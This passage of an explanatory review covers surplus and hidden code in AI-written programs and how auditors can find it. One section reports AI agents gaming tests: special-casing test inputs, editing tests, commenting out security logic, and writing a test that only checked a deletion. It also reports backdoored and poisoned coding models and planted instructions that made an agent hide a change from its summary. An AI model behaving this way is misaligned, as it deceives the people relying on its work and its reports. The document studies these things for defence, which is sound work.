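Surplus code also appears in programs that an AI writes in one go. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) examined models' solutions to HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks. It defines inefficiency broadly, including poor logic, slow code, and problems of readability and maintenance. Of the sampled solutions, 33.54% had more than one inefficiency. This is a share of solutions, so it is not comparable with *SlopCodeBench*'s percentages of lines. The most common inefficiencies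 were redundant steps, duplication and unnecessary conditions, according to the summary by Orlanski and colleagues. Most practitioners who answered a survey agreed that these problems were relevant and common.

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) counted code smells, features of working code that suggest a design problem. In one experiment, they compared five models' solutions to 90 programming-contest problems with one human solution to each. The largest Qwen model wrote 11 functions that were longer than recommended, compared with one in the human solutions. With a more detailed prompt, it wrote 13.

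In another experiment, the same Qwen model worked inside MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. It built five applications, each in four versions with longer and longer lists of requirements. Agents often rewrote the same call to outside software instead of putting it in a shared function. Across the 20 programs, the number of lines and the number of architectural smells (problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other) had a correlation of 0.94. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law".

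The evidence does not support a law of that kind. The correlation uses the total number of smells in each program, and larger programs have more room for them. If every thousand lines contained exactly ten smells, size and smell count would correlate perfectly while quality stayed the same. A decline in quality would show up as more smells per thousand lines in larger programs. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that more detailed prompts do not help, because smell counts did not differ significantly across the four versions. But the longer prompts in this experiment asked for more features, such as coins and menus in a game, rather than better code.

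*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Kadam reports that development sped up only temporarily, while the increases in complexity and in warnings from analysis tools persisted. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced such warnings to AI-written commits in thousands of projects and found that a substantial share of the problems remained in the latest versions. Many of these warnings don't concern surplus code. Kadam also cites a study in which agents' code changes were more redundant than people's, and agents missed more chances to reuse existing code.

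### Newer models

Zhu and colleagues argue that more capable models write more bloated code. Their evidence is that the larger models wrote more of the over-long functions. Many of these functions were in failed solutions to hard problems, where the large models tried to handle every special case while the small ones wrote something short and inadequate. Counting long functions can therefore make a model that barely attempts the task look better.

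In *SlopCodeBench*, verbosity fell from 50% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 32% for GPT 5.5 but rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 48% for Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Kadam tested thirteen models that were current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the stronger ones wrote cleaner code. Success on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had a correlation of −0.97 with erosion on *SlopCodeBench*, and success on recent contest problems had one of −0.96 with maintainability warnings per thousand lines. A few models near the bottom of every agent benchmark probably account for part of these correlations.

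These results contradict the claim that more capable models write worse-structured code, but they do not show that those models write less surplus code. Erosion does not measure surplus, and padding can lower the number of warnings per thousand lines. If code with ten warnings is padded from 500 lines to 1,000 without adding warnings, its rate falls from 20 to 10.

### What causes the surplus

*A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodríguez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier research had left it unclear how and when code smells emerge in generated code. The evidence for popular explanations of surplus code varies widely.

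Patching instead of redesigning is the best-documented pattern. In *SlopCodeBench*, duplication and complexity both grew as agents added features, and the forge program shows the process step by step. The average share of lines that agents changed at a checkpoint also fell from 97.4% early to 29.5% late, although this is partly because a new feature makes up less of a larger program. The evidence establishes that agents patch, but not why. They may do so because they began every checkpoint without the reasoning behind their earlier design, but the study did not test agents that kept it.

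Agents may also duplicate a function because they do not know it exists. In one experiment that Kadam describes, the older model GPT-3.5 reused none of a project's functions when it could not look them up, and wrote redundant new ones. How people organise agents also matters. Another study gave the same short tasks to six teams of agents, all using models from the GPT-4o family. Some teams wrote code 50 to 130% more complex than the others' without solving more tasks. Since the models came from one family, the extra complexity probably came from how the teams divided the work.

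The effect of rewards for passing tests is much less certain. Such rewards, like selection on test results, do not favour concise code. Kadam cites two studies, neither of which examined code quality, in which training made models' answers longer. In one, models trained on human preferences earned higher rewards largely by writing more. In the other, a common training algorithm was biased towards longer responses, especially wrong ones.

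In Kadam's experiments, training two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with a reward that combined correctness and quality reduced maintainability warnings by about 14 per thousand lines. This shows that rewards can affect code, but it does not establish that rewarding models only for passing tests had caused those warnings.

Unneeded defensive checks are common enough that the anti-slop prompt mentions them. Counting defensive checks does not show how many guard against impossible cases, because that depends on which inputs the program can receive. Agents also leave out necessary checks. In *SlopCodeBench*, the pass rate on tests of error handling fell from 80.1% at the start of a problem to 62.2% at the end. An agent that cannot see the tests has some reason to add checks wherever an error seems possible. This could explain the unneeded checks, but that is conjecture.

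Old versions left beside new ones are another likely source of unnecessary code. They would often be counted as cloned lines, but the 96% growth in duplication also includes copies that are both in use. Agents sometimes remove the old version, as in forge, where the agent removed the standard option reader when it wrote its own.

### Language models inside evolutionary search

Some systems combine genetic programming with language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and scores them automatically, much as genetic programming does, but it uses a language model to write new versions instead of relying on random changes. OpenEvolve and ContextEvolve are later systems of this kind.

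There is little evidence on whether AI coding agents leave unnecessary code. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. Few studies of multi-agent systems built to make code faster or more secure also reported on maintainability.

The size equation at least shows what would make programs grow. Its first term depends on whether longer programs score better. If the score is the quality of a mathematical result, surplus code does not lower it. If running time counts, surplus code that runs lowers the score, much as it held back Stevenson's simulated agents, but code that never runs has almost no effect.

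The second term, the model's own tendency to lengthen what it rewrites, compounds even when it is slight. If each rewrite makes a program 2% longer on average and selection ignores length, the program will be about seven times as long after a hundred rewrites. *SlopCodeBench* gives a reason to suspect such a tendency, but its agents had to add a feature at every step, whereas an evolutionary search usually keeps the task the same. In that case, a model might be as likely to shorten a program as to lengthen it.

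Rewarding short or tidy programs can make them less correct, as in genetic programming, where Brameier's strongest pressure for short programs doubled their error. Kadam describes a model that learned to produce programs that were empty or contained only comments when its training rewarded code quality alone. In another study, effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability score. Stronger studies count quality only for programs that pass their tests. This rules out empty programs, but rewarding brevity would still favour deleting needed code that no test exercises.

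## How hidden functions get into AI-written code

Hidden functions can get into AI-written code by accident, when an agent cheats to pass its tests, or when an attacker tampers with the model, the text it reads or the packages it installs. Researchers have measured how often models cheat on tests, but only under artificial conditions. The evidence on poisoned models comes mainly from demonstrations, but attackers have already used planted files and compromised packages against real developers.

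Some of these routes leave a suspicious line in the program. Others leave a trace only in a settings file or package list, and some leave no trace outside the model and the log of the agent's actions.

### Leftovers from development

Programmers often add aids for their own use, such as a debug switch that prints internal data, a default password, or a path that skips payment during tests. If nobody removes or documents these aids, they become hidden functionality, and they are also latent if no test turns them on. Coding agents do the same kind of work and can leave similar aids behind.

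The evidence on how often this happens is thin. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They confirmed 547 cases in which an agent caused trouble during ordinary work. In one, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, which makes the computer ignore those lines. The confirmed cases make up 3.3% of the reports, but this doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people file reports when something goes wrong. It also doesn't measure how often agents leave leftover code, since the cases include deleted data and false claims of success.

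An older experiment doesn't help much more. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models prompts designed to bring out insecure code, and almost half of the resulting snippets contained bugs. But most bugs are not hidden functions, and much stronger models have since replaced those five.

A debug switch leaves a condition in the code and a default password leaves fixed text, so a careful reader can find either one. A disabled check is harder to spot. An agent that comments it out leaves the old lines as a clue, but if it deletes the check, no remaining line shows that the program accepts input it should reject. An auditor then has to compare the program with an earlier version or with its requirements.

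### Code that recognises its tests

An agent under pressure to pass tests can write code that recognises them instead of code that does the job. Suppose the tests for the delivery-fee program use weights of 3, 5 and 8. This version passes them all:

```
1  if w == 3: return 6
2  if w == 5: return 10
3  if w == 8: return 16
4  return 0
```

Every other delivery is free. Lines 1 to 3 are the opposite of latent code because, in the earlier notation, their D lies entirely inside T, whereas the D of latent code lies entirely outside it. Deleting line 1, for example, changes the fee only at weight 3. One of the tests uses that weight, so the test fails and the line looks essential. Line 4 gives the wrong fee for almost every real order, but the tests never reach it.

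In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models cheat when honest work cannot succeed. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. For example, a test might require a function that detects prime numbers to reject 7, which an agent can pass by adding `if x == 7: return False`. The agents were told to put the written task first, so any pass meant they had cheated.

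| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one answer changed | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt, with the option to report a faulty task and stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one answer changed | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 92% |
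| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

Other models cheated as well as GPT-5. With contradictory SWE-bench tests and the strict prompt, OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49% of tasks, and the average for all the models was 38%. But a single model's rate could be 1% or 92% depending on the wording of the prompt, so no one number describes how often models cheat. These rates also come from tasks that nobody could complete honestly, which are presumably rare in everyday work, and from 2025 models that have since been replaced.

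Some of this cheating adds no hidden code to the program. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, so the trace is in the test files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and adding special cases, they wrote values that compare as equal to anything, and functions that count how often they have run and change their output accordingly. Making the tests read-only prevents only the test edits. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

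*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that agents could complete honestly, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows but fail on a query that does both. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The pass rate on the hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points lower on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but up to 100 points lower on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000.

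One agent's "compiler", which should translate any source code into a form a computer can run, was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. That is plainly test-recognising code, but most of the gap may not come from such code, because it also includes honest failures to make features work together. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a sign of gaming, since the specification asked for features to work together, but an agent can misjudge a difficult design without trying to fool anyone.

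The two studies seem to disagree about stronger models. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps. Both results could be true, because a stronger model can complete more tasks honestly but may also be better at finding a shortcut when nothing else works.

Code that recognises tests leaves visible signs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists branches that depend on the names of test files, sample inputs, expected text or local folders. *TestJack* (2026) describes code that catches every failure and reports the one error the test expects. An auditor can read the program alongside its tests and look for matching values.

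*TestJack* also lists code that checks whether it is running under a testing tool. Trying more weights and customer codes will not expose a branch that runs only outside testing, because the environment is also part of the program's input and is the same in every test.

### Poisoned models

An attacker can also alter the model that writes the code. A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does something the attacker chose. This resembles latent code, except that the behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

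Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" study is the best-known early demonstration of hidden behaviour planted in language models. Some of its models inserted vulnerabilities into code when they met a trigger. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models still inserted vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

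Zhan and colleagues then tested what happens when a company unknowingly adapts a backdoored model for software work. They planted a backdoor in three models that made them send out secret credentials whenever a trigger appeared. Training on good examples of harmless work reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning on harmless tasks left it in the same range. When they first prepared a model to withstand such training, the final rate was as high as 76%. Ordinary further training is therefore a poor way to remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

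The poison can also enter much earlier, in the web text a model first learns from. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained them further on clean data. When the trigger looked like ordinary text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare, artificial trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary requests, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards, so the rise with size may not continue in the models most people use.

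Microsoft published two further warnings in November 2026. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the company's researchers planted a backdoor without retraining, by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small components of the model). Two days after Microsoft announced that result, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that attacks on the later stages of training, through poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model), can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

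In Hu and Zhan's experiments and in the neuron-editing demonstration, the harm comes from a command the agent issues while it works. The program it delivers can be clean, so reading or testing it would not reveal the attack. The evidence is in the record of the agent's commands and in the model's weights. Pogorelec reports that other AI agents could spot suspicious changes to the weights, but that reliable detection requires comparing them with those of the original model.

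A poisoned model can also write vulnerabilities into a program. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist, needed about an hour, ten training examples and less than $100 to make an openly available model regularly produce code with a serious vulnerability. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that the flaw could let an outsider run commands on the machine, and that the model kept writing it even in unfamiliar subject areas. An auditor can find such a flaw in the code, but may well take it for an ordinary mistake and not suspect the model.

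Poisoning doesn't always work as intended. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own tools after practising on a set of tasks. Some practice tasks contained an undisclosed "export" mode that could leak data. Neither of the two models tested developed tools that added this mode by default, although one twice built tools that copied it wherever the existing code already had it. With a different poisoned set, agents learned to load data files unsafely when a safe method would have worked.

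These experiments all took place in the laboratory, and none documents a known case of a poisoned coding model in the field. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, but its statement does not cover the other methods. It is not known how common poisoned models are in practice.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A coding agent reads files, comments and problem reports as it works, and it may obey instructions that an attacker has placed in them. This can work even if the model itself has not been poisoned. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration against OpenAI's Codex in which a malicious package planted instructions that made the agent add a five-minute delay to a program and omit the delay from its summary of changes. The delay was visible in the code, but someone who relied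 on the summary would have missed it.

Attackers have used related methods in practice. On June 5, 2026, someone used a contributor's account to add configuration files to a Microsoft project on GitHub, according to the security company StepSecurity. The files made code run automatically when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft projects in an automated sweep. The files controlled the tool directly, so the attack did not require manipulating the model. An audit should therefore cover configuration files too, even though people don't usually think of them as part of the program's logic.

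FeedBagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* lists another incident, in which the attacker did address the agent. It began with instructions planted in a GitHub issue and ended with a malicious package on about 4,000 developers' machines. Counts of affected machines and projects give some idea of the damage, but they don't show how much AI-written code contains something an attacker asked for.

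### Packages nobody asked for

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish and maintain. An agent can add one with a single line, and an auditor then also has to trust everything in it.

Even a genuine package can cause problems if nobody checks that it is compatible. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a 2025 case in which a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding code without changing any existing code. The agent imported a file-storage package without checking whether it would run in that environment. The service crashed, and the developer had to restore the earlier version.

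A package that works today may also become dangerous later. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers got malicious code into two releases of agent-framework, a genuine Microsoft package. The code stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub's automation service. Once installed, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program called the package, so an auditor who found no calls to the package might have wrongly dismissed it as functionless.

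Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. Al Hasan and Biswas call this package hallucination and note that earlier studies had examined it. Installation fails if nobody has published a package under the invented name, but an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name and wait for an agent to install it. Neither the storage package nor agent-framework was invented, so those two incidents are not examples of this attack.

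An added package usually appears in both an import line and the project's list of packages. The import line can be missing, as with agent-framework, so the list is the better place for an auditor to start when finding packages to look up. The exact version matters as much as the name, because only two releases of agent-framework were reported as malicious.

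## Finding code that cannot affect the output

An auditor can find some functionless code without running the program by tracing backwards from the output and identifying the lines that cannot feed into it. The method is fast, and because it uses no test inputs, it does not confuse functionless code with latent code. But it misses functionless code that is connected to the output. On large programs, it also depends on working out which parts call which others, and tools often get this wrong.

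### Walking back from the output

Brameier's method for finding structural introns keeps a set of the variables whose values still matter at the current point in the program:

1. Put the output variables in the set and start from the end of the program.
2. Move up to the nearest line that writes to a variable in the set, and mark that line.
3. If the line always runs, remove the variable it writes to from the set, because the line overwrites any earlier value. If it runs only under a condition, mark the condition too and keep the variable, because its earlier value survives whenever the condition is false.
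4. Add to the set every variable that the marked line and its condition read.
5. Go back to step 2. When no more lines qualify, stop. The unmarked lines are structural introns.

The delivery-fee program returns a, so the set starts with a alone.

| Line | Code | Marked? | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | return a | Yes | a |
| 6 | if code == 730114: a = 0 | Yes | a, code |
| 5 | if w > 10 and w < 5: a = 99 | Yes | a, code, w |
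| 4 | a = a - 1 | Yes | a, code, w |
| 3 | a = a + 1 | Yes | a, code, w |
| 2 | b = a + 7 | No | a, code, w |
| 1 | a = 2 * w | Yes | code, w |

The method removes only line 2. It keeps lines 3 and 4, which cancel out, because it does no arithmetic. It keeps line 5, which never runs, because it doesn't evaluate conditions. It also keeps line 6, and should, because that line is latent.

The set left over at the top of the program lists the inputs that may affect the output. Here it contains the customer code, although the client asked for a fee that depends only on weight. This warning sign appears without the auditor having to guess the trigger, 730114. It would not appear if the trigger were an unusual weight, because the fee is supposed to depend on weight.

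Walking backwards also catches chains of useless lines. Suppose the program had another line, `c = b * 3`, and nothing read c. A search for unread variables would flag c but not b. The backward walk never marks the line that writes c, so it never adds b to the set, and both lines are removed.

The walk visits each line once, so its running time is proportional to the program's length. For Brameier's programs, it took about as long as running the program on one fitness case. Brameier's system scored a copy of each program without its structural introns and kept the full version for breeding. If p is the share of structural introns, this speeds up scoring by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − p), or about five at the 80% average on the medical problems.

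The method as given covers only programs without loops or long jumps. In a loop, a line can affect a line above it on the next round:

```
repeat ten times:
1    total = total + rate
2    rate = rate + step
```

If the output is the total, a single walk passes line 2 before reaching line 1, which reads the rate, so it wrongly leaves line 2 unmarked. The fix is to repeat the walk until it marks nothing new, carrying the set back to the bottom of the loop each time.

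### Compilers, slices and calls

Brameier points out that compilers do the same kind of clean-up. They handle loops and jumps, and many also do some arithmetic, so they may remove lines 3 and 4 when the weight is a whole number. But they remove code only from the translated program, so the source code an auditor reads stays the same.

An auditor can also search for common forms of semantic intron. Brameier's list includes multiplying by 1, comparing a variable with itself, and nesting two contradictory conditions. Multiplying by 0 is subtler. The line `a = b * 0` matters because it sets `a` to 0, but any code that served only to compute `b` does not.

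Program slicing lets the auditor start the backward walk from any variable at any point in the program. The slice contains every line that could affect that variable at that point. In the delivery-fee program, the slice for the returned fee is everything except line 2, and the slice for b is lines 1 and 2. If a program also sends messages or writes files, the auditor can take a slice for each of those actions. Code in none of the slices is a candidate for removal.

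For programs with many functions, tools usually build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They start from the code that runs first and follow every call. Any function they never reach may be dead code. This method finds pairs of functions that are called only by each other, like those in MITRE's entry on dead code. A search for functions without callers would miss such pairs. Because the method checks only whole functions, it would find nothing in the delivery-fee program.

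The hard part is finding all the calls. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the main program calls a function that sets a timer. Six seconds later, the timer runs a piece of code that calls another function, which prints a message. Tracing this chain took three kinds of analysis. One ran the page and recorded the functions that started, one used information about how JavaScript's built-in timers work, and one examined the remaining code. If any one of them had been left out, the function that prints the message would have looked unused.

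The same idea works on larger units. Norman (2023) describes Sensenmann, a Google project that uses the company's build system to map how its programs depend on libraries (collections of shared code). If no finished program includes a library, Sensenmann proposes deleting it. It submits more than 1,000 deletions a week for review and has removed nearly 5% of all the C++ code at Google.

### Two clean-ups of machine-made programs

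*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. Each algorithm has a Setup function that runs once, a Predict function that classifies an example, and a Learn function that adjusts the algorithm using the right answer. The best one classified 84.1% of images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network designed by hand.

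The researchers used an automatic static analysis to remove instructions that had no effect on the final prediction.

| Function | Instructions before | Instructions after |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 4 | 0 |
| Predict | 6 | 5 |
| Learn | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 17 |

Some of the nine removed instructions formed a chain. In simplified form, the relevant lines were:

```
Setup:    s4 = a random number
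Predict:  s6 = cosine of s4
Learn:    s4 = right answer - prediction
          (other lines use s4 to work out the adjustment)
          s4 = s4 + s6
          s4 = a new value that does not depend on the old one
```

Nothing reads s4 between the last two lines, so the addition has no effect. The cosine was used only in that addition, and the random number only in the cosine, so all three lines could be removed. A search for unread variables would have missed them.

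The analysis kept one instruction that looks useless during training. Near the end of Predict, the program replaces its working weights with a version built from the weights of all earlier training steps. In training, Learn always runs next and overwrites them before anything reads them. But when the system scores the finished algorithm, it runs Predict repeatedly without Learn, and the replacement weights then determine the answers. Real and colleagues found that removing this way of combining weights cut accuracy by 4.11%, the largest loss of the six removals they tried. An auditor therefore has to consider every order in which a program's functions can run.

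The clean-up also left in some code that made little difference. One line took the sine of the prediction error, and later lines used the result, so the analysis had to keep it. The researchers removed the sine after a deletion test showed no significant change in accuracy. The sine of a small number is almost the same as the number (the sine of 0.1 is 0.0998), so removing it was an approximation, whereas the static clean-up was exact.

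*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to combine and alter parent programs, producing new ones that predict such things as population density from satellite images. The paper reports that repeated rounds of this produced large programs with many redundancies, even though a language model had replaced random crossover.

Their clean-up first removes any value that nothing uses, unless the program returns it, and repeats this until none remain. On programs without loops, this gives the same result as Brameier's backward walk. The clean-up then removes some code that does feed the output. Each program returns a list of features, such as how much of an area is residential, and a standard statistical method weights the features and adds them up. The clean-up drops every feature whose weight is below 5% of the largest weight, along with the code that computed it.

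Dropping low-weight features can remove code that matters. A feature with large values can have a strong effect despite a small weight. The weights also depend on the training data, so a feature that matters only for a kind of place missing from the data may get a small weight. Dropping that feature carries the same risk for an auditor as deleting latent code.

Adding the clean-up lowered the error in predicting population density by about 9%, both near the training regions and farther away. Removing unused values cannot change a program's own predictions, so that part could help only by improving the search. Mall and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features made the language model worse at combining programs. They did not test the two parts of the clean-up separately.

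### How accurate current tools are

A tool's precision is the share of the code it flags that is unused or unreachable, and its recall is the share of all such code that it flags. Low recall leaves an auditor with more code to read, and low precision can lead the auditor to delete working code.

Malavolta and colleagues measured both for Lacuna, their tool for finding unused JavaScript functions. They tested it on 39 versions of a to-do-list application after working out which functions each version used. They also tested UFFRemover, which flags functions that do not run while a person or script uses the application.

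| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lacuna, 2018 version, reading the code only | 56% | 49% |
| Lacuna, reading the code and loading the page | 82.5% | 97.2% |
| Lacuna, five analyses combined | 88.1% | 54.3% |
| UFFRemover, with a script that uses the main features | 94.9% | 79.1% |

The 2018 figures come from an earlier test on 29 of these applications. At its average rates, the best combination would flag about 118 functions in an application with 100 unused ones. Of those, 97 would be unused and 21 would be in use. That is accurate enough to list functions for a person to review, but not to delete them automatically. Lacuna can more safely replace each suspect function with a short stand-in that fetches the original from a server if anything calls it.

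UFFRemover's higher precision depends on how thoroughly the script exercises the application. A function that handles a rare error looks unused if the script never triggers that error. Tools that monitor a running program share this weakness with test suites.

To-do lists are also much simpler than most commercial websites. Malavolta and colleagues tried Lacuna on 118 popular sites, and it failed on 103. On 96 of them, it could not properly download code that the site loads from elsewhere, and an auditor can't trace calls through missing code. The other seven used newer language features that one analysis did not support.

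Vulture, a widely available checker for Python, reports unused functions, imports and variables. It would flag line 2 of the delivery-fee program but miss line 5, because its search for unreachable code covers only lines after a return statement and very simple conditions. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Vulture to label unused code in Python programs and IntelliJ IDEA, a code editor, for Java programs. The programs were people's answers to online programming problems.

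They then trained their own tool, DCE-LLM. A small language model picks out suspicious files. It estimates which lines are responsible by hiding each line in turn and measuring how its prediction changes. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, then makes the final decision, explains it and suggests a correction.

| Tool | Kind of code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unused | 36.2% | 47.2% |
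| DCE-LLM | Unused | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | Unreachable | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| DCE-LLM | Unreachable | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The scores for unused code show only how well DCE-LLM agrees with Vulture and IntelliJ. If those checkers made mistakes, DCE-LLM learned them, and the scoring counted them as correct when it repeated them. The study therefore doesn't independently measure how accurate the two checkers are.

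The results for unreachable code are more informative, because the researchers planted the code and knew where it was. They used 62 patterns, such as sorting a list and then checking whether its first item is greater than its last. IntelliJ recognised only 18 of them. DCE-LLM was tested on patterns that were not in its training data, so it had not just memorised a list of patterns. Still, planted code may be easier to spot than code that becomes unreachable by accident. The small model can also process only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so the results apply to short programs. GPT-4o is an old model, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

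The most extensive use of such tools is at Meta. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that finds and removes unused code and data, and reports that it has deleted over 104 million lines. The wording suggests that this took one year, but Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports over 100 million lines in five years. SCARF can delete code automatically and prompts developers for input when its analysis is inconclusive. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), it also sends engineers proposed deletions to review, with an explanation of why the code is dead.

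Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that before SCARF deletes data, it checks whether any code refers to the data and whether running systems have used it. Keeping something because it has been used is much safer than deleting it because no use was observed. The line counts show that removal works on a very large scale, but they don't measure precision or recall, because they leave out how many deletions engineers had to reverse and how much unused code remains.

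Current AI agents struggle to remove old code safely. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it made tests fail. Agents had to remove it without seeing those tests. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76.2% of the reinserted lines on average but got every test to pass in only 23% of the 200 tasks. All seven models broke tests that had been passing.

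These numbers show how hard it is to decide which old code the rest of a project still needs. They do not measure how well agents find functionless code, because the reinserted code changed test results and so was not functionless. When the researchers asked three models to repair the project without mentioning clean-up, on a subset of 40 tasks, the share of old lines the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

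### What makes the tools go wrong

When a tool can't determine which function a call will run, it can treat many functions as reachable, but then it keeps some that nothing uses. If it ignores the call instead, it flags functions that are in use as unused. Lacuna combines the calls found by all its analyses, so adding an analysis can only shorten its list of suspected unused functions. That explains why combining five analyses gave high precision but missed nearly half of the unused functions.

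One common source of doubt is dynamic dispatch, where the same call runs different functions depending on the data. If a program contains `parcel.fee()`, the function that runs may depend on whether the parcel is a letter, a box or a pallet. A tool may be unable to detect that the company stopped accepting pallets.

Reflection makes calls even harder to trace, because it lets a program choose a function by building its name as text:

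```
name = "fee_" + country
run the function called name
```

If the country is "no", this code runs `fee_no`, but that name appears only where the function is defined, so a search for callers finds nothing. A dishonest programmer could use the same method to make a hidden function look unused. Malavolta and colleagues note that some JavaScript tools avoid the problem by requiring programmers not to use reflection, but an auditor can't impose that rule on existing code.

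Configuration can also start code that no other code calls. Spring, a toolkit for Java programs, starts some services because of labels attached to them. In *I Used an AI Agent to Delete 5,000 Lines of Dead Code*, yunjeongiya excluded everything with such a label from the search and accepted that some dead code would remain.

Sometimes an auditor cannot tell from the code alone whether part of it is still needed. When Jedi, a Python tool, ended support for Python 2, its developers deleted a function and a two-line branch that only that version needed. The code had a purpose until then, and an auditor could not have learned from reading it that the developers no longer cared about Python 2. Whether such code is functionless depends on which systems the auditor counts as possible inputs.

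Side effects require a change to the backward walk. Brameier's method assumes that an instruction only stores a result, so it could discard a line like the one that emails card numbers in MITRE's example. Before the walk begins, the auditor therefore has to mark every line that sends, saves or displays something. That requires knowing what each function does, including functions in outside packages. If it is unclear what a function does, the safe choice is to keep the call.

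Public interfaces are also hard to audit because their callers may be in programs the auditor can't see. A function in a shared library can have no callers in its own project and thousands elsewhere. Even callers within the project are easy to miss. In one *RepoClean* task, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. It then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. The new test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed because it called the missing method.

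### Why no tool can find everything

Better tools can reduce these errors, but no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether a given line is functionless. A short argument proves it. Let P be any program that uses its own variables and whose output is ignored, and consider:

```
1  a = 2 * w
2  run P
3  a = 0
4  return a
```

If P eventually stops, line 3 runs and changes the fee for every weight except 0. If P never stops, the program gets stuck on line 2 with or without line 3, so line 3 is functionless. A tool that could always classify line 3 correctly could therefore always tell whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Brameier reaches the same conclusion by noting that removing all surplus code would require deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which is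 also impossible in general.

The proof still allows auditors to succeed on particular programs. For example, a single backward walk shows that line 2 of the delivery-fee program is functionless. If a program always stops and has a limited number of possible inputs, an auditor could in principle try them all. But a condition that depends on 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations to check. Solvers, which can also search for triggers, often settle such questions without trying every combination, but no known method is fast in every case.

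## Deleting code to see whether it matters

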